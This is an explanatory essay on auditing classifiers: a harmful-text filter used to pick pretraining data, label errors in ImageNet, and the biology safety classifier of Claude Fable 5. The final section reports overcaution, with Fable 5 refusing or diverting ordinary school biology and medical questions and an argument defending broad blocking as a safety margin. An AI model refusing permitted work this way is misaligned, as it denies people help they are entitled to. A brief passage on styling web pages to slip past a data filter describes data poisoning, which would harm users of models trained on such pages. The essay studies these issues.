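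One of their checks couldn't have detected such a bias. They compared the new classifier's scores for ordinary web pages with its scores for encyclopedia-like articles written by a language model, and took the higher scores for the articles as a sign that the classifier measures quality. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz's experiment gives us reason to expect that encyclopedic style raises the scores by itself. A better check would compare pages with the same content in different styles, and pages in the same style with different content.

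A developer who only wants higher benchmark scores may not care what the filter measures, but it matters more when someone has a reason to get past the filter. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz warn that people could plant web pages to influence the models trained on them. A propagandist who knows that an encyclopedic tone raises the score could rewrite a page in that tone before publishing it, making the filter more likely to accept it.

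## Checking a harmful-text classifier score by score

The FineWeb-Edu classifier was both trained and tested on Llama's scores. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) had a different language model reread documents that a harmful-text classifier had flagged. Of the documents that the classifier gave its highest score, the second model gave only 2.7% the same score. A higher threshold would have removed many false positives, but the documents still flagged might not have been any more likely to be harmful.

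Minder and colleagues wanted to give a language model good values from the start of its training. They inserted short comments, written in the voice of the assistant the model would become, into about a tenth of the training documents. They used the classifier to choose half of the text that received comments, and took the other half from documents it had rated safer.

### What the scores mean

Maini, Goyal and colleagues built the classifier to clean the training data of a language model called SafeLM (*Safety Pretraining*, 2025). The classifier rates each document from 0 to 5. The table gives examples from the scoring instructions and the share of documents in Minder and colleagues' deduplicated source collection that received each score.

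| Score | Examples from the instructions | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing unsuitable for children | 77.4% |
| 1 | Mild swearing, references to alcohol | 9.7% |
| 2 | Minor insults, mild medical or financial advice without a disclaimer | 8.2% |
| 3 | Stereotypes, moderate violence, brief mentions of weapons or crimes | 2.7% |
| 4 | Slurs, extremist beliefs, detailed advice that could lead to harm | 1.0% |
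| 5 | Hate speech, violent threats, instructions for illegal acts, private details published without consent | 1.0% |

A document gets the highest score it qualifies for, so a single feature is enough to determine its score. A newspaper report that briefly mentions weapons can therefore score 3, although few people would call it harmful.

A language model wrote the training labels, but the paper is inconsistent about which one. According to the abstract, GPT-4 labelled 10,000 examples. A later passage describes them as expert-annotated, and the annotation section names GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model. An appendix lists a larger training mix of 30,000 FineWeb pages, most of them safe, plus 3,000 texts from each of three other sources, the forum 4chan and two collections of toxic writing.

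Maini and colleagues wanted to catch as much unsafe text as possible, so they gave errors on examples scoring above 0 extra weight in training. For their larger classifiers, including the type that Minder and colleagues used, the weight was 100. If a share p of some group of similar texts is unsafe and errors on those texts count λ times, the best score for the group is

λp/(λp + 1 − p).

With λ = 100 and p = 0.01, the weighted probability that a document is unsafe is about 0.5. A classifier that only separated safe from unsafe text would therefore call a document unsafe once its actual chance of being unsafe passed about 1%. The real classifier chooses among six scores, but the effect is similar. If a document has a 95% chance of deserving a 0, a 3% chance of deserving a 5 and a 0.5% chance of deserving each of the other scores, the weighting makes 5 the most likely output.

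### What the second model found

Claude Opus 4.6, a language model made by Anthropic, reread and rescored 975 documents that the classifier had given a 5 and another 1,000 that it had given a 3 or a 4. Of the documents with a 5, Claude gave 2.7% a 5 and 61% a 0 or 1. It lowered the scores of 85% of the documents with a 3 and 98% of those with a 4, and raised only three of the 1,000 to a 5.

According to Minder and colleagues, typical false positives were WHOIS lookups (records of who registered a web address), piracy keywords, spam written for search engines, safety data sheets and source code.

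They responded to the low precision by setting a fairly low threshold of 3. Like the developers of the weapons filter, they preferred false positives to misses. A false positive did very little harm here because it only added a comment to a harmless document, whereas a harmful document below the threshold got no comment unless it was in the random sample of lower-scoring text.

In *reflection sample 2k* (Minder, Moskvoretskii, Singhal and colleagues, 2026), a public sample of the commented documents, the classifier gave a 5 to a few lines of a web crawler's log. The inserted comment includes the words "no ethical obligations arising from this raw data".

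The same threshold caused a bigger problem for one of the paper's comparison models, which was trained without documents scoring 3 or above. Most of those documents were probably harmless, so the model's results are evidence about this filter, not about a more precise one.

### A lower score can still be harmful

To find the precision, we need the share of documents with a 4 that Opus placed at 3 or higher. A document that Opus moved from 4 to 3 is still above the threshold, so the 98% figure doesn't mean that 98% of these documents were harmless.

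For the classifier's 3s, the share that Opus scored at or above the threshold is 15%, because any score below 3 is below the threshold. For its 4s, the share is at least 2%, but it could be 100% if Opus moved all the others to 3. For its 5s, Opus scored 61% at 0 or 1, which is below the threshold, and 2.7% at 5, which is above it. The remaining 36% got a 2, 3 or 4, so the share is between 2.7% and 39%.

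The next table applies these shares to 100,000 documents.

| Classifier's score | Documents | Share at 3 or above according to Opus | Number at 3 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2,700 | 15% | 405 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 2% to 100% | 20 to 1,000 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 2.7% to 39% | 27 to 390 |
| All flagged | 4,700 | 10% to 38% | 452 to 1,795 |

The top of the range for the 4s is very unlikely, since Opus moved most of the 3s and 5s below the threshold. But even the most favourable reading gives a precision of only 38%.

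### What a threshold of 5 would gain

Raising the threshold from 3 to 5 would drop 3,700 of the 4,700 flagged documents. Between 425 and 1,405 of those (11% to 38%) would be harmful by Opus's scores. That is less than half, so by the score-band rule total errors would fall by 890 to 2,850.

Raising the threshold from 3 to 5 might not improve precision, though, which is between 10% and 38% at 3 and between 2.7% and 39% at 5. If 15% of the 4s and 10% of the 5s were really harmful, for example, precision would fall from 14% to 10%. The higher threshold would also miss at least half of the harmful documents that the classifier now flags, and possibly nearly all of them. Minder and colleagues could easily tolerate false positives, so raising the threshold would have been a bad choice for them.

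The higher threshold looks better if the classifier is meant to catch only severe text. About 27 of the 1,000 documents that scored 5 would be severe, compared with about 11 of the 3,700 that scored 3 or 4. Raising the threshold from 3 to 5 would increase precision from 0.8% to 2.7% but miss 11 of the 38 severe documents. The scores therefore contain some information about severity, but about 97% of the documents flagged at the higher threshold would still be false positives.

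Part of the problem is that these scores measure how harmful a document is, not how certain the classifier is. The spam filter's scores rise with the chance that an email is spam, but this classifier can give a 5 to a document with a small chance of being very harmful and a 3 to one that is almost certainly a little harmful. Raising the threshold therefore selects for severity and still includes the doubtful 5s.

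A developer who wanted more certainty could instead add up the probabilities that the classifier gives to scores of 3, 4 and 5, and set a threshold on the total. Because of the weighting in training, that threshold might have to be very high. Minder and colleagues don't report trying this. It would help only if harmful documents had higher totals than web logs and spam, which the developer could check on a sample.

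### What the classifier may have learned

The typical mistakes suggest what the classifier's learned rule might be, but the following explanations are inferences. Nobody has tested them.

Some of the mistakes may come from features that the instructions mention. A WHOIS record often contains a name and address, and the instructions assign a score of 5 to publishing private details without consent. A list of piracy keywords mentions illegal activity without explaining how to do it. Chemical safety data sheets are full of words such as "toxic" and "fatal", although they are meant to prevent harm.

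Source code and server logs are harder to explain this way. The added toxic examples came from a forum and collections of comments and statements, while most of the safe examples came from FineWeb. The classifier may have learned a shortcut, like the chest drain in the X-rays, that text unlike ordinary web prose tends to be unsafe.

Developers could try to separate these explanations by replacing the names in WHOIS records with blanks and putting the same names into an ordinary paragraph. If the blanked records still scored 5 and the paragraph scored 0, the format would be the more likely cause.

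Other high scores follow from the instructions and aren't mistakes by the classifier. The documents with a 3 in *reflection sample 2k* include a newspaper report on foreign fighters in Bosnia, a description of a film series about Joan of Arc and other women warriors, and a Buddhist tale in which a king orders an execution. Each mentions violence or weapons, so the instructions arguably require a 3. Even a classifier that followed the instructions perfectly would flag these documents, so if the makers don't want to treat such documents as harmful, they need to rewrite the instructions.

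If Opus used a narrower definition of harm than the classifier's labels, that difference partly explains its low agreement. For example, *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) tested existing safety classifiers on whether a whole chatbot exchange was safe, rather than whether the request was harmful, and found precision between 5% and 50%. Training on labels for whole-exchange safety improved every classifier.

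Language models can also score harmless text as harmful. Maini and colleagues tried several small models as scorers, and one gave a 4 to an article about robotic sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation exposure. The article contained a joke about a glowing ball in the sky. Another model gave a 3 for "illegal activity" to a page of Christmas worksheets. GPT-4o rated both pages safe.

### Designing a spot-check

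In a good spot-check, the checkers first divide the documents into score bands and draw a random sample from each. A simple random sample of 1,000 documents from the audited collection would contain only about ten that scored 5, too few for reliable estimates about them.

They should also mix the samples together and hide the scores. A reader who knows that a document got a 5 will look harder for something wrong with it, and a reader who knows that every document was flagged may expect harm everywhere. The same precaution makes sense when the reader is a language model.

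When combining the bands, the checkers have to weight each one by its size. Opus found 26 severe documents among the 975 with a 5 and three among the 1,000 with a 3 or a 4. Pooling the samples gives 29 out of 1,975, or 1.5%. But only 1,000 of every 4,700 flagged documents have a 5, so the correct estimate is

(1,000 × 2.7% + 3,700 × 0.3%)/4,700 = 0.8%,

if the second sample contained 3s and 4s in their usual proportions. Pooling would nearly double the apparent share of severe documents.

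The weights also depend on what is being measured. Documents scoring 3 or above made up 4.7% of the collection with duplicates removed, but 5.5% of the training tokens. Someone who wants to know how much harmful text a model trained on should weight the bands by tokens and count repeated documents as often as they appear.

Finally, each estimate needs an interval. The simplest 95% interval for a share p found in n documents is

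p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n).

For 26 out of 975, p is 2.67% and the interval runs from 1.7% to 3.7%. This formula works badly for rare cases. For three out of 1,000, it gives a lower limit below zero. The Wilson interval avoids this problem. With z = 1.96, its limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²))/(1 + z²/n).

The interval is 1.8% to 3.9% for documents scored 5 and 0.1% to 0.9% for documents scored 3 or 4. The two intervals do not overlap, so the difference between the bands is unlikely to be chance.

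These intervals account for sampling error but not for Opus's scoring errors, which matter a lot when the category is rare. Suppose Opus gives a score of 5 to 80% of severe documents and, by mistake, to 1% of the rest. If the true share of severe documents is p, the reported share is 0.8p + 0.01(1 − p), which has the same form as the formula for the gamma-ray labels. A reported share of 2.7% then means a true share of 2.1%. If Opus instead gives a 5 to only half of the severe documents and to none of the rest, the true share is 5.3%, above the top of the interval. To measure these error rates, people would have to reread some of the documents that Opus scored, including some it rated as harmless.

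### Looking for what the classifier missed

Both of the audit's samples came from documents scoring 3 or above, so the audit can't measure how much harmful text fell below that threshold, as Minder and colleagues acknowledge. Reading more flagged documents wouldn't help, because every missed document is in the 95.3% of the collection that the classifier didn't flag.

Such a check might catch one document in *reflection sample 2k*, an article about the drug daratumumab. The classifier gave the article a 0, but the model's comment included a warning that the article's medical claims might mislead patients. Under the scoring instructions, bad medical advice can deserve a 2 or even a 4.

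Suppose checkers read 300 random unflagged documents and find nothing harmful. If a share m of all unflagged documents is harmful, the chance of this result is (1 − m)³⁰⁰. For m = 1%, that chance is about 5%, so the true rate could still realistically be about 1%. If checkers read n documents and find nothing harmful, the 95% upper limit on m is about 3/n.

At a rate of 1%, the classifier would miss about 950 harmful documents in every 100,000. It flags between 452 and 1,795 harmful ones, so its recall could be as low as 32%. If 3,000 checked documents were all clean, the upper limit on the rate would be 0.1%, or about 95 missed documents, and recall would be at least 83%.

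Checkers can save effort by sampling more heavily from the scores just below the threshold. For the most precise estimate of the overall rate, they should sample each band in proportion to its size multiplied by √(p(1 − p)), where p is their best guess at its share of harmful documents. If they guess 3% for documents scored 2, 1% for 1s and 0.1% for 0s, then 3,000 readings should include about 870, 600 and 1,530 of these, respectively. A simple random sample would need about 5,200 readings for the same precision. Checkers still have to read many 0s because even a tiny rate in such a large band adds up to many harmful documents.

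### When readers disagree

Two careful readers may score the report from Bosnia differently. Chew and colleagues distinguish sources of error that could each explain the difference: a hard document, a reader's lasting tendency, or a passing lapse. In their example of a lasting tendency, one person twice rejects the true claim that a lack of vitamin D can increase the risk of fractures, while another accepts it both times.

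Checkers can separate these sources by having several readers score each document and some readers score the same document twice. If a reader changes their own answer, the cause is probably a lapse. If one reader consistently scores higher than the others, the cause is a lasting tendency. Minder and colleagues had only one reader, Opus, so having it read more documents would have given a more precise estimate of how Opus scores documents, but would not have shown whether other readers score them the same way.

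Sometimes readers label a text differently because they understand harm differently, and none of them has made an error. Chew and colleagues extend their model to let each reader have their own true answer, and they give a test for whether this fits a set of labels better than one true answer shared by all readers.

*The Disagreement Deconvolution* (2021) found that toxic-comment classifiers that seemed accurate when compared with a majority vote did much worse against the settled opinions of individual readers. If 70% of readers consider a comment toxic, a classifier that flags it matches the majority but contradicts the other 30%, and no threshold can make it agree with everyone.

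Simple agreement can also make readers look more consistent than they are. If two people each rate 30 documents out of 1,000 as severe but have only 15 in common, they agree on 97% of the documents. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the actual agreement, A, with the agreement expected by chance, E:

(A − E)/(1 − E).

Chance alone would give the two readers 94% agreement, so their kappa is only 0.48.

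Minder and colleagues used kappa elsewhere in their project. Six of them reviewed samples of the inserted comments, and they adjusted a language model's instructions until its verdicts resembled their own. Over about 50 revisions, kappa rose from 0.37 to 0.55, with agreement on about 80% of verdicts. Kappa could differ by about 0.13 between runs with the same instructions. A similar comparison for the 1,975 flagged documents would show how closely Opus's scores match people's. The checkers could then report the classifier's precision separately for each reader, so that anyone choosing a threshold could see how much the precision depends on whose definition of harm they use.

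## ImageNet: relabelling the test images

Researchers usually compare classifiers on a fixed test set and treat its labels as correct. The best-known example is ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Researchers train on about 1.28 million of its images and usually test on another 50,000, called the validation set, because the labels of the official test set aren't public. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled all 50,000 and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. The training labels came from the same process, so a classifier can raise its test score by learning the same mistakes.

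### A search term and a yes-or-no question

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) describes how ImageNet's makers collected the labels. For each class, they typed its name and synonyms into several image search engines, in English and other languages. For whippets, they also tried "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound". They then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to read a definition of the class and pick out the images that contained it. They kept an image if a convincing majority of workers picked it.

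The search term therefore fixed the label, and the workers could only accept or reject it. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, point out that the workers didn't know what the other classes were. A worker asked whether a photo of a school bus shows a "passenger car" may well say yes, without knowing that "school bus" is also a class.

The workers also had instructions to ignore other objects in the picture. A photograph of a desk that came up in a search for "monitor" got that label even if it also showed a keyboard and a mouse, which have their own classes. If it had come up in a search for "mouse", its label would have been "mouse".

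Tsipras and colleagues had new workers choose among several candidate labels for 10,000 of the validation images. Of these images, 2,156 showed objects from at least two classes, and in 650 of those, most workers thought the main object was not the labelled one.

ImageNet's makers had checked 1,500 test images and found only five errors. They probably judged each label by itself, as the workers had, so they could have missed images that another class fitted better.

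### New labels and smaller gains

Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) were the first to relabel the whole validation set, in *Are we done with ImageNet?* They started with 19 classifiers that suggested labels and narrowed these down to six, whose suggestions covered 97% of the labels that experts had chosen for 256 sample images. They kept an image's original label if all six classifiers agreed with it, which left 24,889 images for people to check.

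Five people looked at each of these images and answered yes, no or maybe for up to eight suggested labels at a time. A statistical model estimated how often each person was wrong and combined their answers. This produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. The researchers set aside the other 3,163 images because none of their suggested labels was accepted.

Under the new scoring, a classifier's answer is correct if it matches any of the image's labels. Each extra point of accuracy on the original labels went with 0.86 extra points on the new ones among the weaker half of the classifiers tested, but only 0.51 among the stronger half. Two of the strongest classifiers matched the new labels slightly better than the original labels did (90.5% compared with 90.0%).

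Some of the missing gain came from classifiers learning which of several objects the label would name. Beyer and colleagues compared the classifiers with an imaginary one that recognises every object in a picture and names one at random. It would match the label "desktop computer" 29.9% of the time, because these pictures usually also show a monitor and a keyboard. Two leading classifiers matched that label 71.1% of the time.

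Tsipras and colleagues found that classifiers beat random choice even when the label didn't name the main object, so they can't have done it only by naming the most prominent object, which would be reasonable. For example, they often answered "pickelhaube" (a spiked German helmet) for pictures in which people thought the military uniform was the main object. A classifier can do this by learning that uniforms are common in pictures labelled "pickelhaube", while the helmets are rare in pictures labelled "military uniform".

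### Confident learning

Having people check every label is expensive. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, developed a method for choosing which ones to check. It needs only the given labels and a classifier's predicted probabilities.

The first step is to get predictions for examples that the classifier hasn't trained on, since it may have memorised the labels of its training examples. Northcutt and colleagues split the data into four parts, train on three and predict the fourth, then repeat this until every example has a prediction.

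The method then sets a threshold for each class, equal to the average probability of that class among the examples labelled with it. An example's likely label is the class whose threshold it reaches. If it reaches more than one threshold, its likely label is whichever of those classes has the highest probability, and if it reaches none, the method leaves it out of the count.

Suppose there are six photographs, three labelled "fox" and three labelled "dog", with these invented probabilities.

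| Photograph | Given label | Probability of fox | Probability of dog | Likely label | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fox | 0.95 | 0.05 | Fox | 0.90 |
| B | Fox | 0.75 | 0.25 | Fox | 0.50 |
| C | Fox | 0.10 | 0.90 | Dog | −0.80 |
| D | Dog | 0.10 | 0.90 | Dog | 0.80 |
| E | Dog | 0.25 | 0.75 | Dog | 0.50 |
| F | Dog | 0.55 | 0.45 | None | −0.10 |

The threshold for foxes is (0.95 + 0.75 + 0.10)/3 = 0.60, and the threshold for dogs is (0.90 + 0.75 + 0.45)/3 = 0.70. Photograph C is labelled "fox", but its dog score reaches the dog threshold. Photograph F scores highest for "fox", but that score, 0.55, is below the fox threshold, so F has no likely label.

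The third step counts the examples for each pair of given and likely labels.

| Given label | Likely fox | Likely dog |
|---|---|---|
| Fox | 2 | 1 |
| Dog | 0 | 2 |

The method then scales each row to the number of examples with that label, which turns the 2 in the second row into a 3. It therefore estimates that one of the six labels is wrong. To choose which photograph to review, it ranks them by margin, which is the probability of the given label minus the highest probability of any other class. C has the lowest margin, so a person reviews it. Checking every photograph where the classifier's best guess differed from the label would have meant reviewing F as well.

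Separate thresholds for each class help when a classifier is more confident about some classes than others. If it seldom gives any dog a probability above 0.6, the threshold for dogs falls below that level.

Northcutt and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the method finds all the wrong labels and no others. The main conditions are that the noise is class-conditional, that each label is given to examples of its own class at a higher rate than to examples of any other class, and that the classifier's errors never push a probability across a threshold.

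### Errors in ten test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, applied the method to ten well-known datasets of images, text and audio. They showed each flagged example to five workers, who chose between the given label, the classifier's suggestion, both and neither. If fewer than three workers chose the given label, they counted that label as an error. For two very large datasets, they checked only a sample of the flagged examples.

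On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the suspects as errors, but the share ranged from 15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 90% for a set of sound clips. The estimated share of wrong test labels averaged at least 3.3% and ranged from 0.15% for MNIST to about 10% for QuickDraw, a set of sketches. In ImageNet, the workers confirmed 2,916 of 5,440 suspects, and these confirmed errors make up about 6% of the validation set.

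These figures are minimums because the workers saw only the images that confident learning had flagged. Experts later reviewed a sample of ImageNet images and found errors in 41% of the flagged images and 16% of the rest. Since only 11% of the images had been flagged, Northcutt and colleagues concluded that the total error rate was closer to 20%. At those rates, confident learning had found only about a quarter of the errors.

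The 20% includes many images where the given label and the suggestion both applied. Without those images, the total implied by the experts' figures is about 9%, closer to the 12% that Volkov and colleagues found.

Correcting the errors hardly changed the ranking of 34 ImageNet classifiers across the whole validation set. But the ranking almost reversed on just the images where workers had agreed on a replacement label. NASNet, a large network, fell from first by the original labels to 29th by the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first.

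To see when this would affect the overall result, Northcutt and colleagues randomly removed correctly labelled images. ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 once the share of images with a corrected label rose from 2.9% to about 9%.

They suggest that larger networks are better at learning the systematic errors in the labels. But the way they chose the images probably exaggerates the reversal. Both the suspect images and the replacement labels came from ResNet-50's predictions, so ResNet-50 was bound to do well on the corrected labels, and it rose to second place. ResNet-18 has a similar design and may make similar predictions. A fairer test would use images chosen without any of the competing classifiers.

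### Why copying errors pays

Suppose a test set has 100 photographs of school buses, and 60 of them are labelled "passenger car". The training images have the same pattern of errors. A classifier that calls them all school buses matches 40 of the test labels, and one that calls them all passenger cars matches 60. Researchers who choose by test score will pick the second, even if they test on more images labelled the same way.

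A threshold tuned on these labels has the same fault. Suppose a company wants to flag school buses, and one score band holds 100 photographs. Sixty show a school bus, but only 40 are labelled as school buses. Measured against the labels, raising the threshold above this band removes 60 false positives and adds 40 false negatives, so errors appear to fall by 20. In reality, it removes 40 false positives and adds 60 false negatives, so errors rise by 20. The company would choose the higher threshold, and its test results would support the choice.

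### Errors the classifier has learned

Confident learning has a related weakness, because it finds a wrong label only if the classifier predicts a different one. Suppose photograph C shows a breed of dog that the training data often label as a fox, and the classifier now gives it a 0.70 probability of being a fox. The fox threshold rises to 0.80, and C's dog probability of 0.30 is far below the dog threshold. The method would therefore estimate no errors.

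Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, gives evidence that this happens often. He compared the predictions of 103 classifiers with the labels from Volkov and colleagues. When an image's original label was wrong, a typical classifier still predicted that label about 47% of the time, which can't be chance with 1,000 classes. Some of the agreement may come from mistakes in the relabelling, since for 14% of images the 2020 and 2026 relabellings disagree about whether the original label is right.

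An image is more likely to be mislabelled if many classifiers all fail to predict its label, but checking only such images misses most of the errors. Of the images for which none of 66 classifiers predicted the original label, 61% were mislabelled, compared with 11.1% of all images. But these images accounted for only about a fifth of the wrong labels in the validation set. For each of the other mislabelled images, at least one classifier had predicted the same wrong label.

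The 2020 relabelling had the same gap. Beyer and colleagues kept a label without checking it whenever six classifiers agreed with it, so an error that all six had learned would have remained. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the errors flagged by confident learning didn't match those that people recognised.

Removing only the label errors that a classifier can find can still improve accuracy. Beyer and colleagues dropped the training images whose labels differed from a strong classifier's held-out predictions, which left about 90% of the data. After long training, a standard network reached 83.3% accuracy on the new labels, compared with 81.6% without the cleaning.

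Calibration can make the list of suspected label errors more accurate. Chibane and colleagues show this on a toy dataset in which one class makes up 10% of the examples and each class has five wrong labels. Without calibration, the ten most suspicious examples were all in the small class, because the classifier was generally less confident about that class. With calibration, they came from both classes.

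Calibration can change the ranking of suspected label errors even when it preserves the order of the scores. An example is more suspect when its given label has a lower probability, so raising the probability of one class makes examples with that label less suspect and examples with other labels more suspect.

Chibane and colleagues also tested four detection methods on 19 datasets, with labels generated by simple rules. They removed the examples each method flagged, trained a new classifier on the rest and measured its loss on clean test labels. Calibrated detectors did significantly better, and the benefit remained when the labels used for calibration were noisy or few. But calibration is unlikely to reveal an error that is as common in those labels as in the training data. Developers would need some carefully relabelled examples to find it.

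### Relabelling in 2026

Volkov and colleagues relabelled every image from scratch, including those where classifiers agreed with the original label. They trained seven annotators, who studied related classes together and then drew a box around each prominent object. Besides the 12% of labels that were wrong, they found that 33.3% of images showed more than one class and 3.8% showed none of the 1,000 classes. In an earlier relabelling of 625 classes, *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) found no correct label for about 5% of images.

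The team expected clear guidelines and trained annotators to be enough, but they had to keep revising the guidelines and class definitions as new problems came up. At first, they asked annotators to label every visible object, but they dropped this rule because the labels then depended on how hard each person looked for tiny objects. They also reviewed difficult images where GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, disagreed with the annotators. In about half of these cases, the annotators accepted its answer or added it to their own. A second pass through the images is under way.

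The new labels provide a fairer test than was available in 2021, because nobody chose the images based on one model's mistakes. The table gives accuracy for four of the ten models tested, excluding images that show none of the classes. The last two columns use the new labels and cover only images with a single class.

| Model | Original labels | New labels | Original label was right | Original label was wrong |
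|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 96.9% | 35.6% |
| EfficientNetV2 | 87.1% | 88.2% | 93.8% | 36.7% |
| SigLIP2-g | 86.7% | 89.0% | 94.2% | 42.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.5% | 77.6% | 80.9% | 46.1% |

The first two models were trained on ImageNet's labels. SigLIP2-g learned to match images with text, and GPT-5.4 is a general-purpose model. EVA-02 beats GPT-5.4 by 16 points where the original label was right and trails it by about 10 where the label was wrong. We would expect this pattern if EVA-02 had learned the errors in the labels.

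However, the annotators could see suggestions from models that work with both images and text. Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that these suggestions may have influenced the annotators, which would favour SigLIP2-g and GPT-5.4. Either way, the overall ranking changed little. The top two of the ten models kept their places, and EfficientNetV2 fell from third to fifth.

Label errors are a bigger problem in test sets built from difficult images. ImageNet-Hard, for example, consists of images that one classifier got wrong in all 324 zoomed and cropped versions. Guo found that 32% of its images from ImageNet had no correct label among the accepted answers. Even an easy image counts as a failure if its label is wrong, so collecting failures also collects label errors.

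The effect of the correction depends on the scoring. The accuracy of the best of Guo's 103 models rose from 62.5% to 70.5% when he added the new labels to the accepted answers. It rose only from 64.3% to 65.3% when he accepted just the new labels and left out images with no ImageNet class. Under this stricter scoring, the model no longer got credit for matching wrong labels. The top ten models moved at most two places in the ranking.

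Another set of difficult images, ImageNet-A, doesn't seem to have this problem. One person labelled a sample without seeing the models' answers and found errors in about 10% of the images that could be decided, roughly the same as in ImageNet. To build ImageNet-A, people selected clear pictures of single objects from the classifier's failures, which probably removed many of the wrong labels.

Guo tried a similar check on 5,735 validation images that at least 50 of 66 classifiers got wrong. For 444 of them, both relabellings gave only the original label. Another 36 models averaged 22% accuracy on all 5,735 images and 44% on those 444, so even the images with confirmed labels were difficult.

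## Claude Fable 5's biology classifier: rewriting the category and retraining

In August 2026, Anthropic changed the category that one of its classifiers was meant to detect, whereas the ImageNet relabelling aimed for better labels within the existing 1,000 classes. The classifier screens biology questions sent to Claude Fable 5, a language model Anthropic had released in June, and it had been diverting school homework questions to a weaker model. Anthropic rewrote its rules, retrained the classifier, and reported about 85% fewer diversions. That is good evidence that the classifier now blocks fewer harmless questions, but almost no evidence about how many dangerous ones it misses.

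### Blocking almost all biology

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes one model released in two forms. Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted organisations, while Fable 5 went to everyone, with classifiers that check each request for several risky subjects, including biology and chemistry. When a classifier flags a request in Anthropic's apps, the user sees a notice and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback.

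Earlier models had a classifier for a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic was no longer sure this was enough, because the models had become better at real scientific work and well-resourced groups might want their help with dangerous research. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 describes a test in which six biologists, each working with an expert on language models, planned how to protect crops from an engineered fungus. Two of the three teams with a general microbiologist produced better plans than all three teams with a plant disease specialist. Six teams is a small sample, but the result suggests the model can make up for missing expertise.

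Anthropic therefore launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that refining the classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months, and that misuse could be catastrophic. It also describes a "safety margin" of requests that the classifier blocks even though they are very likely benign.

The rule for unequal harms supports a margin. If missing a dangerous request is 10,000 times as bad as an unnecessary fallback, the classifier should block any group of requests in which more than about one in 10,000 is dangerous, even though nearly everyone in such a group has a harmless purpose. The rule doesn't justify blocking questions that pose no danger at all, and Fable 5's classifier blocked many of those.

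### Caterpillars and mitochondria

The Verge, a technology news site, tested Fable 5 in June. According to IT之家's *Anthropic最强AI模型Claude Fable 5拒绝回答基础生物问题* (2026), a Chinese report on that test, Fable 5 refused to describe a cell membrane, explain what causes hay fever, or explain how asthma drugs work. It sometimes answered "what is DNA". Opus 4.8 fully answered nearly all the questions that Fable 5 refused.

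Anthropic suspended the model on 12 June because of a US export control order, and the complaints resumed when it returned in early July. NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026) reports that users posted screenshots of blocked questions about caterpillars and mitochondria. A doctor had asked for the top ten unanswered questions in cancer research. The on-screen notice described the safeguards as "intentionally broad right now".

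At launch, Anthropic had said that fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions. That average covers all subjects. If 3% of sessions were about biology and all of them fell back, they would add only three percentage points to it.

A fallback does little harm when Opus can answer just as well, as it presumably can for questions about caterpillars. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, defends the launch by arguing that the practical alternative to falling back to Opus 5% of the time was using Opus all the time. This is a good argument for releasing the model with a crude filter, but not for keeping the filter crude. The harm was greater for software developers who used the model directly, because by default they got a refusal instead of an answer from Opus.

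### Why a higher threshold might not have helped

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an independent test posted on a personal website, sent 120 harmless multiple-choice questions from a standard set of exams to Fable 5. Opus 4.8 answered all of them.

| Exam subject | Questions blocked, of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
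| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 each |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. If the classifier compares a single score with a single threshold, four virology questions must have scored lower than all 15 school biology questions. No threshold could therefore have allowed the giraffe question and blocked those four. Fifteen questions per subject are too few to rule out chance, and the virology questions were no more dangerous than the others. Still, the results fit a classifier whose scores depend on how obviously a question is about biology rather than on how much harm the answer could do.

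The labels could explain this. Anthropic hasn't released the launch rules, but if they covered nearly all biology, a question about giraffes and a request for help with a lethal virus would have had the same positive label in the training data. A classifier that learned those labels perfectly would score both close to 1. Any remaining difference between their scores would have little to do with danger, so no threshold could reliably separate them.

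### New rules, then new data, then a new classifier

Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's written rules, which it calls a constitution, to exempt harmless uses in detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. Finally, it checked that the new version would still "generally trigger" for harmful requests and for dual-use research, which could serve good or harmful purposes.

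Anthropic had to rewrite the category before retraining the classifier, because more training data written under the old rules would have taught it to block requests about giraffes more reliably. Rewriting the rules without retraining would not have changed the scores. The hospital algorithm also improved when its makers replaced cost with a measure that included illness, but they could take the new label from existing records, whereas Anthropic had to define the new category before anyone could label examples of it.

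Under the new rules, Fable 5 should answer everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology, and help healthcare professionals with more clinical tasks. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back to another model, which is now the newer Opus 5.

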